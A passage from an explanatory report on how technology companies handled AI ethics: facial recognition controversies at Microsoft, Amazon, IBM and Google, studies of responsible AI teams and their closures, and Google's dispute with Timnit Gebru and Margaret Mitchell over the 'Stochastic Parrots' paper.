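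Microsoft took action as well as making statements. In April 2019 it said it had refused to supply a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The system's training images were mostly of white men, and Microsoft feared that police would stop too many innocent women and members of minorities. It also deleted a database of 10 million facial images that it had used for training.

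That October, the media reported that AnyVision, an Israeli company in which Microsoft had invested, was secretly watching Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to lead an audit. The audit found that AnyVision had not run a mass surveillance programme there, but Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped investing in other companies' facial recognition. The sale suggests that Microsoft did not want the audit only as cover, because the finding gave it a good excuse to keep the shares.

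Microsoft's support for regulation had limits. In January 2020 Smith expressed reservations about a European proposal to temporarily ban facial recognition in public places. He argued that the technology had benefits, such as finding missing children, and that people could improve it only by using it. Microsoft also lobbied heavily for a Washington State law on facial recognition, which Smith praised when it passed. Like Diageo's campaign for responsible drinking, this lobbying fits both Zadek's civil stage and what Oliver calls manipulation, since Microsoft was helping to write the rules for a product it intended to keep selling.

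### Amazon disputes the tests

Amazon launched its system, Rekognition, in November 2016 as part of its cloud computing business, and a year later added the ability to search for faces in real time. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was marketing Rekognition to police for identifying suspects. A petition against sales to government collected 150,000 signatures, and some Amazon employees protested. Amazon replied that the technology was not the problem. It argued that people could also use a computer to commit a crime, and nobody proposed banning computers.

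In July the ACLU spent $12.33 testing Rekognition on members of Congress. It built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for matches with pictures of every senator and representative. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress, as Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

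Amazon objected that the ACLU had used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Rekognition scores each possible match, and the user sets the threshold, which is the minimum score for a match to be reported. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson said that 80 percent was acceptable for pictures of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company advised police to use at least 95 percent. Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's cloud AI business, then recommended 99 percent in a blog post. Amazon repeated the test on a larger set of photographs and reported no misidentifications.

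Amazon's objection has some technical merit, because the number of false matches does depend on the threshold. But Amazon had chosen the default threshold, and within days it raised the threshold it recommended to police from 95 to 99 percent. It also clarified that a police force that ignored the 99 percent recommendation was not using Rekognition irresponsibly, so the recommendation gave little protection to someone whose face resembled a suspect's.

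Amazon responded similarly in January 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini reported that Rekognition misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Wood replied the next day in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019). He deflected the criticism by arguing that the researchers had not used the service properly, and denied that the service was biased, saying that Amazon had found no differences in accuracy by gender or race in similar tests of its own.

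Amazon then published guidelines for police, including human review of matches and openness about how police used the technology. In May 2019 a group of shareholders proposed that the company stop selling facial recognition to governments and study the technology's threat to civil rights. The board recommended a vote against the proposal, describing the technology as a powerful tool for catching criminals and finding missing people. Shareholders rejected the proposal at the annual meeting. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, said the company would continue selling to government, but he also called for federal laws against misuse.

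A year later, Amazon declared its support for the Black Lives Matter protests and put a banner on its home page. Critics called this hypocritical because Amazon still had contracts with the police. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. It changed its policy without conceding that the critics' tests were right.

### Google gives up a product it did not sell

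Google was not part of *Gender Shades* because it offered no public gender classifier at the time. Its first large controversy over image recognition came in 2015, when its Photos app labelled a picture of a user and his friends, who were black, as "gorillas". Google apologised but could not immediately fix the problem.

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out certain kinds of surveillance. That December it said it would not offer general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the European proposal for a temporary ban, but Microsoft had reservations about it.

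Wen and Holweg regard Google as the most accommodating of the four, but they also note that its cloud service mostly detected faces in pictures without identifying anyone. Google probably gave up less by declining to enter the market for facial recognition than Amazon would have by turning away existing customers. Google's decision was still useful to critics because it showed that a large cloud company could do without the product.

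### Why did the companies answer differently?

Wen and Holweg suggest three possible causes for other researchers to test. A company may resist more when the technology makes money, or is expected to. It may also resist when the technology is central to its strategy, as facial recognition was to IBM's plans for Watson. It may give in more readily when the criticism contradicts its public values, as at Google, where protesters quoted the company's motto, "Don't Be Evil".

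The first explanation fits Amazon's figures poorly. Rekognition had sales of about $3 million in 2018, roughly one dollar in every 8,600 of Amazon's $25.7 billion cloud revenue. Wen and Holweg point to expected growth in sales to public bodies, which is reasonable but requires evidence of what Amazon's managers expected at the time. Strategic importance might explain why IBM kept improving its system, but not why it became the only one of the four companies to abandon the technology altogether. The third explanation is hard to test because most large companies publish values that critics could quote against them.

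The criticism also differed more between the companies than Wen and Holweg allow. IBM and Microsoft received the same audit in the same month, but Amazon's critics first objected to its sales to police, and Google's largest dispute in 2018 concerned military drones. Better data can fix a biased classifier but can't satisfy a demand to stop selling to the police. The companies may therefore have responded differently partly because their critics asked for different things. Four companies are too few to separate this effect from the three causes Wen and Holweg propose.

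Wen and Holweg also checked whether the controversies hurt the companies financially. They compared each company's weekly share price with the price they would normally expect, from four weeks before the first critical media report to four weeks after. They did the same with an index that scores the tone of news coverage. Both measures moved briefly, but they found no significant long-term effect.

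This is weak evidence that bad publicity does no lasting harm. Eight weeks is too short to reveal slow damage, such as the loss of employees or government contracts, and many other events affect the share price of a company as large as Amazon. But the result suggests that investors put little pressure on these companies to change, which matches Zadek's account of Nike's shareholders.

### Promises about police use

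The four companies' commitments differed in how much they gave up and how long they were meant to last.

| Company | Commitment | When it could end |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Left the facial recognition business in June 2020 | No date or condition given |
| Amazon | Suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020 | After one year at first, then extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Said in June 2020 that it did not sell the technology to police and would not start | When federal law regulates it |
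| Google | Declined from December 2018 to sell general-purpose facial recognition | When it has resolved its questions about technology and policy |

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements in the same month, after nationwide protests against police violence. The timing suggests that they were reacting to an outside event and to one another, more than learning separately. Amazon also doesn't fit a fixed sequence of stages well, because it was still defending police sales in 2019 and suspended them a year later. A supporter of Zadek could reply that Amazon's police guidelines were a short compliance stage.

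All four promises were voluntary, and every company except IBM said when its promise could end. Wen and Holweg follow the companies only to 2021, so their study shows that public pressure could stop sales to the police, but not whether the companies were still keeping their promises in 2026.

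## What happens to the ethics and safety teams that companies set up?

After the public criticism of 2018, large technology companies hired more people to put their published AI principles into practice, work the industry usually calls "responsible AI". Some joined central ethics teams, and others worked alone in a product group. Google also appointed a council of outsiders. In interviews, many of these workers describe colleagues who agreed with them but still put the launch date first. Several of the best-known teams have since closed.

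### Decoupling

The idea of decoupling, which Nike's history illustrated, goes back to a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Organisations often adopt formal policies to satisfy outside pressure, and managers may never check whether staff follow them. A head teacher, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see it carried out.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who distinguished two kinds of gap. The first is between policy and practice, when staff do not do what the policy says. The second occurs when staff follow the policy faithfully but it has little effect on the result it was meant to achieve. If the company with the telephone assistant published a policy on accents but never ran a test, that would be the first kind. If it ran the test every year with actors reading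 a script in a quiet room, that would be the second, because staff would be following the policy without helping callers with strong accents.

The gap between practice and result is harder for outsiders to see, because the company can produce test reports and training records. Bromley and Powell expected this gap where results are hard to measure and where employees take up a cause that began outside the organisation. AI ethics meets both conditions. They also expected organisations to keep such work in a unit separate from the main business and to reform it repeatedly.

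### How a concern fails when nobody opposes it

In 2022, Sanna Ali, then at Stanford University, and three colleagues contacted more than 150 people to learn what ethics workers do day to day, and interviewed 25 of them. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may be biased in either direction. People under the strictest agreements may have had the worst experiences, but people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

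"Sam" (all the names are pseudonyms), who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said of one product team's reaction that "no one was antagonistic to it", but the team had a launch to get to. Ali and colleagues identify four features of these companies that explain how a concern can fail even when no one opposes it.

Companies put product launches ahead of ethics work. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers allocate the time and money. A fairness test may need new data, people to label it and a few extra weeks, all of which depend on a product manager. Product teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, often after training the model, when changing direction was expensive. "Morgan", a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend an ethics team that got in the way of someone else's launch.

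Ethics is also hard to measure. Technology companies judge their progress by a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and set quarterly targets to match. "James" was an intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Even engineers willing to test for fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no answer in the law or the research.

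Most ethics workers had no authority to demand a change, so they relied on persuasion and on knowing the right people. Frequent reorganisations broke up these working relationships and could undo months of effort. James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

Finally, people who raise ethics concerns bear the risk themselves. Promotions depend on launches and metrics, and someone who delays a launch can expect little credit. "Dave", who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he would have had to tell a team to cancel its product at the last minute, with no protection if that went badly. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

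This can happen even if nobody at the company opposes the researcher. The head of product at the telephone assistant company could fully agree with her, ask how large a gap in error rates would be acceptable, and launch on schedule while she tried to work it out. By the time she had a figure, the company might have moved that manager to another product.

Some managers may not know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This sample is too small to prove much, but "Siva", a director at a company whose algorithms academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias, gave a similar impression. He said he had never needed the fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up.

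Ethics workers have an interest in explaining why their advice failed, so it helps to observe their colleagues as well. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates, step-by-step instructions and training courses. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to. A data scientist filled in the part of a template that helped with her task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. The researchers could not record the meetings and saw only one organisation, but their observations match the interviews in showing that busy people treated the forms as paperwork.

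### Earlier and later studies

These problems existed before 2022. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was being prepared for release.

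Both groups of researchers found that ethics workers lacked suitable metrics and depended on personal contacts. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because both found some interviewees through other interviewees and may have reached some of the same circles. Rakova and colleagues sort the practices they heard about into common, emerging and hoped-for, with organisations moving from reacting to scandals towards anticipating harm. This resembles Zadek's stages, except that the final stage was mostly something interviewees hoped for.

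Deadlines may not be the whole explanation. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies, and found three sets of beliefs that conflicted with their work. Ali and colleagues list them as technological solutionism, meritocracy and market fundamentalism. Roughly, these are the beliefs that every problem has a technical fix, that the industry's talented people are the best judges of what to do, and that a company can do only what the market rewards. Colleagues who hold all three will encourage an ethics worker to build a software tool, let the engineers decide what its results mean, and drop it if it reduces sales, however much time there is before a launch.

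External auditors, whom companies or others engage to examine an algorithm, also struggle to get their advice accepted. In a survey of auditors published in 2022 by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, 80 percent said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. The survey does not show that companies reject most of the advice they get, because the 80 percent includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored.

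*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups found it even harder than large companies to make room for the work. Staff shortages contributed to burnout, and some workers feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

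The same review found progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal, and many developers did not think the subject concerned them. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and, at some companies, performance targets for documenting how models behave. One researcher, Vaast, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

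The two findings are compatible, since a company can give someone a title and a procedure without giving them enough time. The count of 120 studies shows how often researchers hear the complaint, but it doesn't measure how much harm results. Interviews were by far the most common method, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which may have influenced its account of progress, though it also describes the failures openly.

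More recent interviews suggest that better procedures have not removed the strain. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of repeatedly raising fairness in meetings that end with performance targets. One said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery".

### Teams that companies closed or moved

Interviewees need anonymity, so readers can rarely check their accounts against events. The closure of a well-known team is easier to follow.

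Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The council had eight members and a purely advisory role, and was due to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council just over a week after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Because the council closed so early, no one learned whether Google would have taken its advice.

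Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability had a better record. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led it. In 2021 the team tested the software that cropped pictures for users' feeds, after users complained that it preferred white faces. The tests found a bias towards white people and towards women. Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically in its phone app, and the team published the evidence behind the change. In November 2022, days after buying the company, Elon Musk laid off about half its employees, including nearly everyone on the team. He attributed the layoffs as a whole to Twitter's losses, which he put at more than $4 million a day.

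Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team showed product designers how to apply principles written by another group, the Office of Responsible AI. In October 2022 a reorganisation cut it to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined but promised that the team would survive, saying, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023.

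The team had recently warned in a memo that users of Bing Image Creator, a tool that produces pictures from written descriptions, could type an artist's name and get images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before releasing the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before release to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft may have made other changes.

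Meta closed two teams in just over a year. One was its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for long-term harms in products such as Facebook and its virtual reality headsets. The team had about two dozen members when it closed in September 2022 (Fortune, 2022). According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals but preferred separate teams for separate issues, and it expected most of the staff to stay at the company in other jobs.

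In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as bias in its models. Most members moved to the division building generative AI products, which Meta said would bring them closer to product development. 波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants have stopped needing ethicists again"), says more harshly that Meta wanted to develop large models faster and reduced ethics review to a rubber stamp. The article comes from the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese competitor, so it may be biased. It also presents the break-up as the reason the ethicist Chloé Bakalar left Meta for OpenAI. She probably did not move until 2025, though, since The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported that she spent under a year at OpenAI.

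Google has reorganised its ethics and safety work several times. In February 2021, after the dispute with Gebru, it brought its responsible AI teams together under one head, according to Grant and Bass's *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). By March 2023 it had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs, according to Fortune (2023). In August 2026 it was preparing to move a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech also raises a concern about the team's access in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.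 People who no longer work alongside a model's developers may hear about its problems later, though they are also free of the developers' deadlines.

| Body | What it did | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 (8 members) | Was to advise on difficult uses of AI | It could not work as intended | Google promised to seek outside views in other ways |
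| Twitter's machine learning ethics team, closed 2022 | Tested Twitter's algorithms and published results | Company-wide losses | Nearly all its staff lost their jobs |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team, closed 2022 (about 24) | Looked for long-term harms in products | Separate issues need separate teams | Most staff were expected to take other jobs at Meta |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, closed 2023 (about 30, then 7) | Helped designers apply AI principles | Product teams should do more of the work | Most staff moved elsewhere in Microsoft in 2022; the last members were laid off |
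| Meta's Responsible AI team, closed 2023 | Worked on bias and other faults in models | Staff should be closer to product development | Mostly the generative AI division |
| Google's AI responsibility team, move announced 2026 (about 90) | Looked for risks in new models | Part of a wider reorganisation | Global affairs |

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI has also closed safety teams, including Superalignment in 2024, though it disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. The evidence for 2025 is more general. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) describes many technology companies shrinking or renaming their responsible AI and diversity programmes from late 2024, under economic or political pressure. It links these changes to government action in the United States and Britain and to a backlash against "woke" technology.

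News reports are a poor guide to how often companies close ethics and safety teams, because reporters rarely cover teams that keep operating. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, for instance, survived the layoffs of 2023. Closing a team also doesn't show that its work has stopped. Someone would have to follow the reassigned staff and check whether they still had time to review products.

### Is it ethics washing?

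Critics who accuse these companies of ethics washing have plenty of evidence. Companies advertised principles and teams, gave the teams little power, and in some cases closed them when they were in a hurry. Microsoft's case is unusually clear because an executive was recorded giving commercial pressure as the reason for breaking up the team.

The charge of ethics washing is a claim about motives as well as results, but interviews with ethics workers reveal much more about results. Frimpong distinguishes ethics washing, which concerns the image a company presents to outsiders, from "ethics suppression", in which reviewers lose influence over decisions without anyone necessarily intending it. One cause is that legal, policy, security and product departments each handle part of the problem, so none is clearly responsible for solving it. Outsiders could be unable to tell whether a company with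 this structure is sincere or cynical.

The volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed also don't fit a simple charge of ethics washing, because a company gains little publicity from work that its employees do unofficially. Ali and colleagues likewise found that ethics workers sometimes succeeded, depending on who was present and how well they got on. They reject both the companies' claim of thorough reform and the critics' claim that the work is purely for show. That seems the fairest reading of the interviews, although a company can still exaggerate its occasional successes in public.

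Elettra Bietti objects to "ethics bashing". She argues that some critics have come to treat ethics itself as a corporate tool, and so dismiss the moral reasoning they need to explain what companies do wrong. The Bing memo is a good example of that reasoning. Its writers called it "ethically suspect" to tell users that they fully owned images that closely copied someone else's work. An artist suing an AI company could make much the same argument. But Bietti's defense of moral reasoning gives no reason to think that a particular company listens to it.

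### Should ethics specialists work in product teams?

Microsoft and Meta both argued that specialists do more good on product teams than on a central one. In March 2023, Microsoft said it had been building ethics into its engineering since 2017 and had "hundreds" of employees working on it, according to Fortune.

The interviews partly support this argument. If product managers control the time and money, and most have never heard of the ethics team, an ethicist who works near them should have a better chance of speaking to them before they train the model. Some of Rakova's interviewees valued such roles. In Zadek's model, moving responsibility from a compliance department to the managers of the core business is also a sign of progress.

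But Nike's compliance staff could do little until someone questioned the bonuses its buyers earned for price and speed. An ethicist who joins a product team may report to a manager with the same kind of incentive. A lone specialist also has fewer colleagues to back them up, and 波波夫 argues that spreading responsibility across a company dissolves dedicated oversight. The former Microsoft employees who spoke to Platformer said the central team had been useful because product staff had looked at the company's principles and not known how to apply them.

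Neither Microsoft nor Meta published figures that would settle the question, such as how many faults reviewers found or launches they delayed before and after the change. Without them, the best clue is whether the company also changed what it rewards. Moving an ethicist into a product team looks like a serious attempt at reform if the product manager's bonus depends partly on fixing the faults the ethicist finds, but more like a way to weaken the ethicist if the bonus still depends only on the launch.

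### What has worked

Interviewees in both main studies described things that helped. Those who joined a project at the idea stage found teams more willing to take their suggestions. "Kate", who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This tactic is sensible but works only for harms that also make the product worse. For example, it would not help stop an image generator from copying artists' styles, because perfect copying makes the product better for many users.

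Deng and colleagues report that customer demands and legal requirements also persuade managers to fund ethics work. For example, work on making models' decisions explainable gained support inside companies when customers asked for it. Arguments about long-term profit are less reliable, and several studies warn that such arguments encourage work that looks good over work that prevents harm.

Two recent experiments tried to reach employees who had no interest in ethics. In one, Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm that a participant's own system might cause. One story describes maintenance software that delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, which leaves the only disabled employee trapped inside. Among the 29 practitioners tested, those who read the stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible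 harms as those who read ordinary examples, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment measured attention, and nobody yet knows whether that attention leads to safer products or fades as people read more stories.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, worked with a start-up that had about ten people in development and related roles, and where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act and asked the developers to compare them with their existing work, propose ways of meeting them and choose which to do first. The developers welcomed requirements that would help users or make their own work easier, but regarded those that mainly served to prove compliance as box-ticking. The researchers then tracked how the company implemented three of the requirements. The company's products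 did not fall into the law's high-risk categories and its leaders already supported the project, so a large company under pressure to launch would be a much harder test.

None of these methods helps much when a product should not launch at all. Rakova and colleagues put this problem to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that other business considerations could not override. Ali and colleagues found the closest equivalent at a few companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project. If the assessment classed the product as a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. Interviewees who had worked under this system mostly liked it, but they were a small minority of those interviewed.

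## How do companies control what their own researchers publish?

Ethics specialists who can't delay a launch may still be able to publish their findings, but companies have a lot of control over this too, because they employ many of the people who study the harms of AI. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, compares AI with the chemical and mining industries, where independent experts are sceptical of company-funded pollution research. Company researchers, by contrast, were central to AI ethics from early on.

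### How publication review works

An author usually submits a draft through an internal system, such as Google's PubApprove. A manager or subject specialist reviews it, and lawyers may too. They can approve the paper, ask for changes or refuse permission to submit it to a journal or conference.

Suppose the researcher who tested the telephone assistant wants to publish its error rates. A reviewer could fairly ask her to remove a caller's name, recheck a miscounted group of calls, or leave out details of the speech model that a competitor could copy. If she had found a way to make the assistant reveal medical records, the company could ask her to wait until engineers had fixed the flaw. But the reviewer might ask her to change "misses urgent calls" to "shows some variation", leave out the product's name, or wait until after the launch.

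Selective review misleads readers even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company completes 20 equally sound studies, and half of them reflect badly on its products. It publishes all 10 favourable studies and 2 of the others. Readers see favourable results in 10 of 12 papers, or 83 percent, when the true share is 50 percent. They can't correct for this unless they know how many papers the company held back.

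According to Simonite, Google managers held up the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they debated whether Google should discuss discrimination by computers in public. The paper was published in 2016.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru, co-author of the *Gender Shades* audit, joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team had some influence on products. For example, it helped persuade Gmail's engineers to stop suggested replies from referring to an engineer as "he" by default.

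In September 2020 Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the ethics of large language models, the systems that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They decided to write a paper with one of Bender's students, Mitchell and three other Google researchers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reviewed earlier studies and reported no new experiments. They made four main arguments:

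- **Cost:** training large models takes a lot of money and electricity. The authors cited a 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing one model with an automated search for the best design, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Wealthy organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hurts poor communities first.
- **Data:** text from the internet overrepresents some groups and contains abuse and stereotypes. Developers collect so much of it that nobody can check what is there. The authors recommended building only datasets small enough to document.
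- **Research effort:** the race to build larger models draws researchers away from other approaches.
- **Illusion of meaning:** people read intentions into fluent text even though, the authors argued, the model has no understanding of it. The title compares such a model to a parrot. Extremists could use one to fill message boards with propaganda, and readers may trust a smooth but wrong translation. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

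Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine used its own language model, BERT. The draft mentioned BERT more than a dozen times but also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3. One academic who read the submitted version told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

### From approval to departure

Gebru told Google's communications department about the project early on. In October she mentioned it to Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, who replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it". She submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. Her colleagues, in a letter quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), wrote that a subject expert and her manager, Samy Bengio, had approved it, but they dated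 the approval to September. Gebru and her co-authors then sent the paper to an academic conference on fairness.

In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, called Gebru to a video meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Bengio received a document listing criticisms of the paper, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not to give her a copy. Gebru's notes list complaints that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak about the technology. They also include a claim that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that the authors would withdraw the paper or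 remove their connection to Google.

The next day Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave Google after taking time to prepare her team. The second went to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* gives the full text. Gebru accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because no one was accountable for the results.

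On 2 December Kacholia rejected the deal and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's email to colleagues were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

### Two accounts of what happened

Google's position is that Gebru resigned. In an email to staff, Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google accepted her decision to leave. His main criticisms were that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback, allowing one day for a review that required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. Dean pointed out that Google had already approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

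Gebru said Google had fired her, and she and Mitchell denied that she had offered to resign. "You can't even have your scientific voice," she said in an interview quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020). Her colleagues' letter called the review irregular because the authors received no written feedback and had no chance to revise the paper, although the final version was not due for more than a month.

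Gebru and Google agree on most of the facts about her departure. She had made a conditional offer to leave on a date still to be arranged, and Google chose an immediate date partly because of an email she had sent to other people. Google can reasonably say that she raised the possibility of leaving, but Google itself decided to end her job at once, and its complaint about her conduct makes that decision look more like a dismissal.

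Gebru's colleagues reported that most internal approvals at Google came just before the external deadline and 41 percent came after it. If their figures are right, Google often ignored the rule it was enforcing, which weakens Dean's point about lateness.

Dean's scientific objection had more substance. In February 2021 he told staff that the environmental argument relied on data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when more accurate figures were available. Gebru defended the citation, which other institutions had also used. The draft had 128 references and did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. Even if Dean was right, the authors could have quickly corrected a bad estimate, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

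It is also unclear whether Google normally checked papers this way. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google AI researcher, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Google later told Simonite that managers had been less open with Gebru partly because they feared she would spread their feedback around the company. That secrecy kept the authors from fixing the faults. Google's scientific objection was worth discussing, but the way it handled the objection is hard to defend as quality control.

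Simonite could not find out who decided to block the paper. Some employees suspected that teams closer to Google's products resented the authors for working on their subject, so protecting search revenue may not have been the only motive.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the protests

The published paper lists four authors, one under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to its acknowledgements, seven people wrote it, but some were required by their employer to remove their names.

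By then Google had locked Mitchell out of its network, as Kahn (2021) reported in January in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*. Simonite's sources said Mitchell had written a program to search her work email for notes about alleged discrimination. Google fired her on 19 February. In a statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

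Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a real security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination. The comparison Martin recommends would help show whether Google retaliated. If Google usually fired managers who moved files like these, Mitchell's criticism may have made no difference, but if it usually gave them a warning, her dismissal looks like retaliation. Google has the records to check this. It finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure on the day it fired Mitchell and did not release the findings.

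Nearly 2,700 Google employees and thousands of outsiders signed an open letter supporting Gebru. They asked Google Research for "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. In mid-December, Gebru's former team wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to reinstate Gebru and to stop Kacholia from managing them, writing of Kacholia that they had "lost trust in her as a leader", according to Fortune (2020).

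Outside academics also had some leverage, because AI conferences depend on unpaid reviewers and Google contributed the most papers. Some refused to review its work. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian researcher, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Bengio left Google for Apple after 14 years.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

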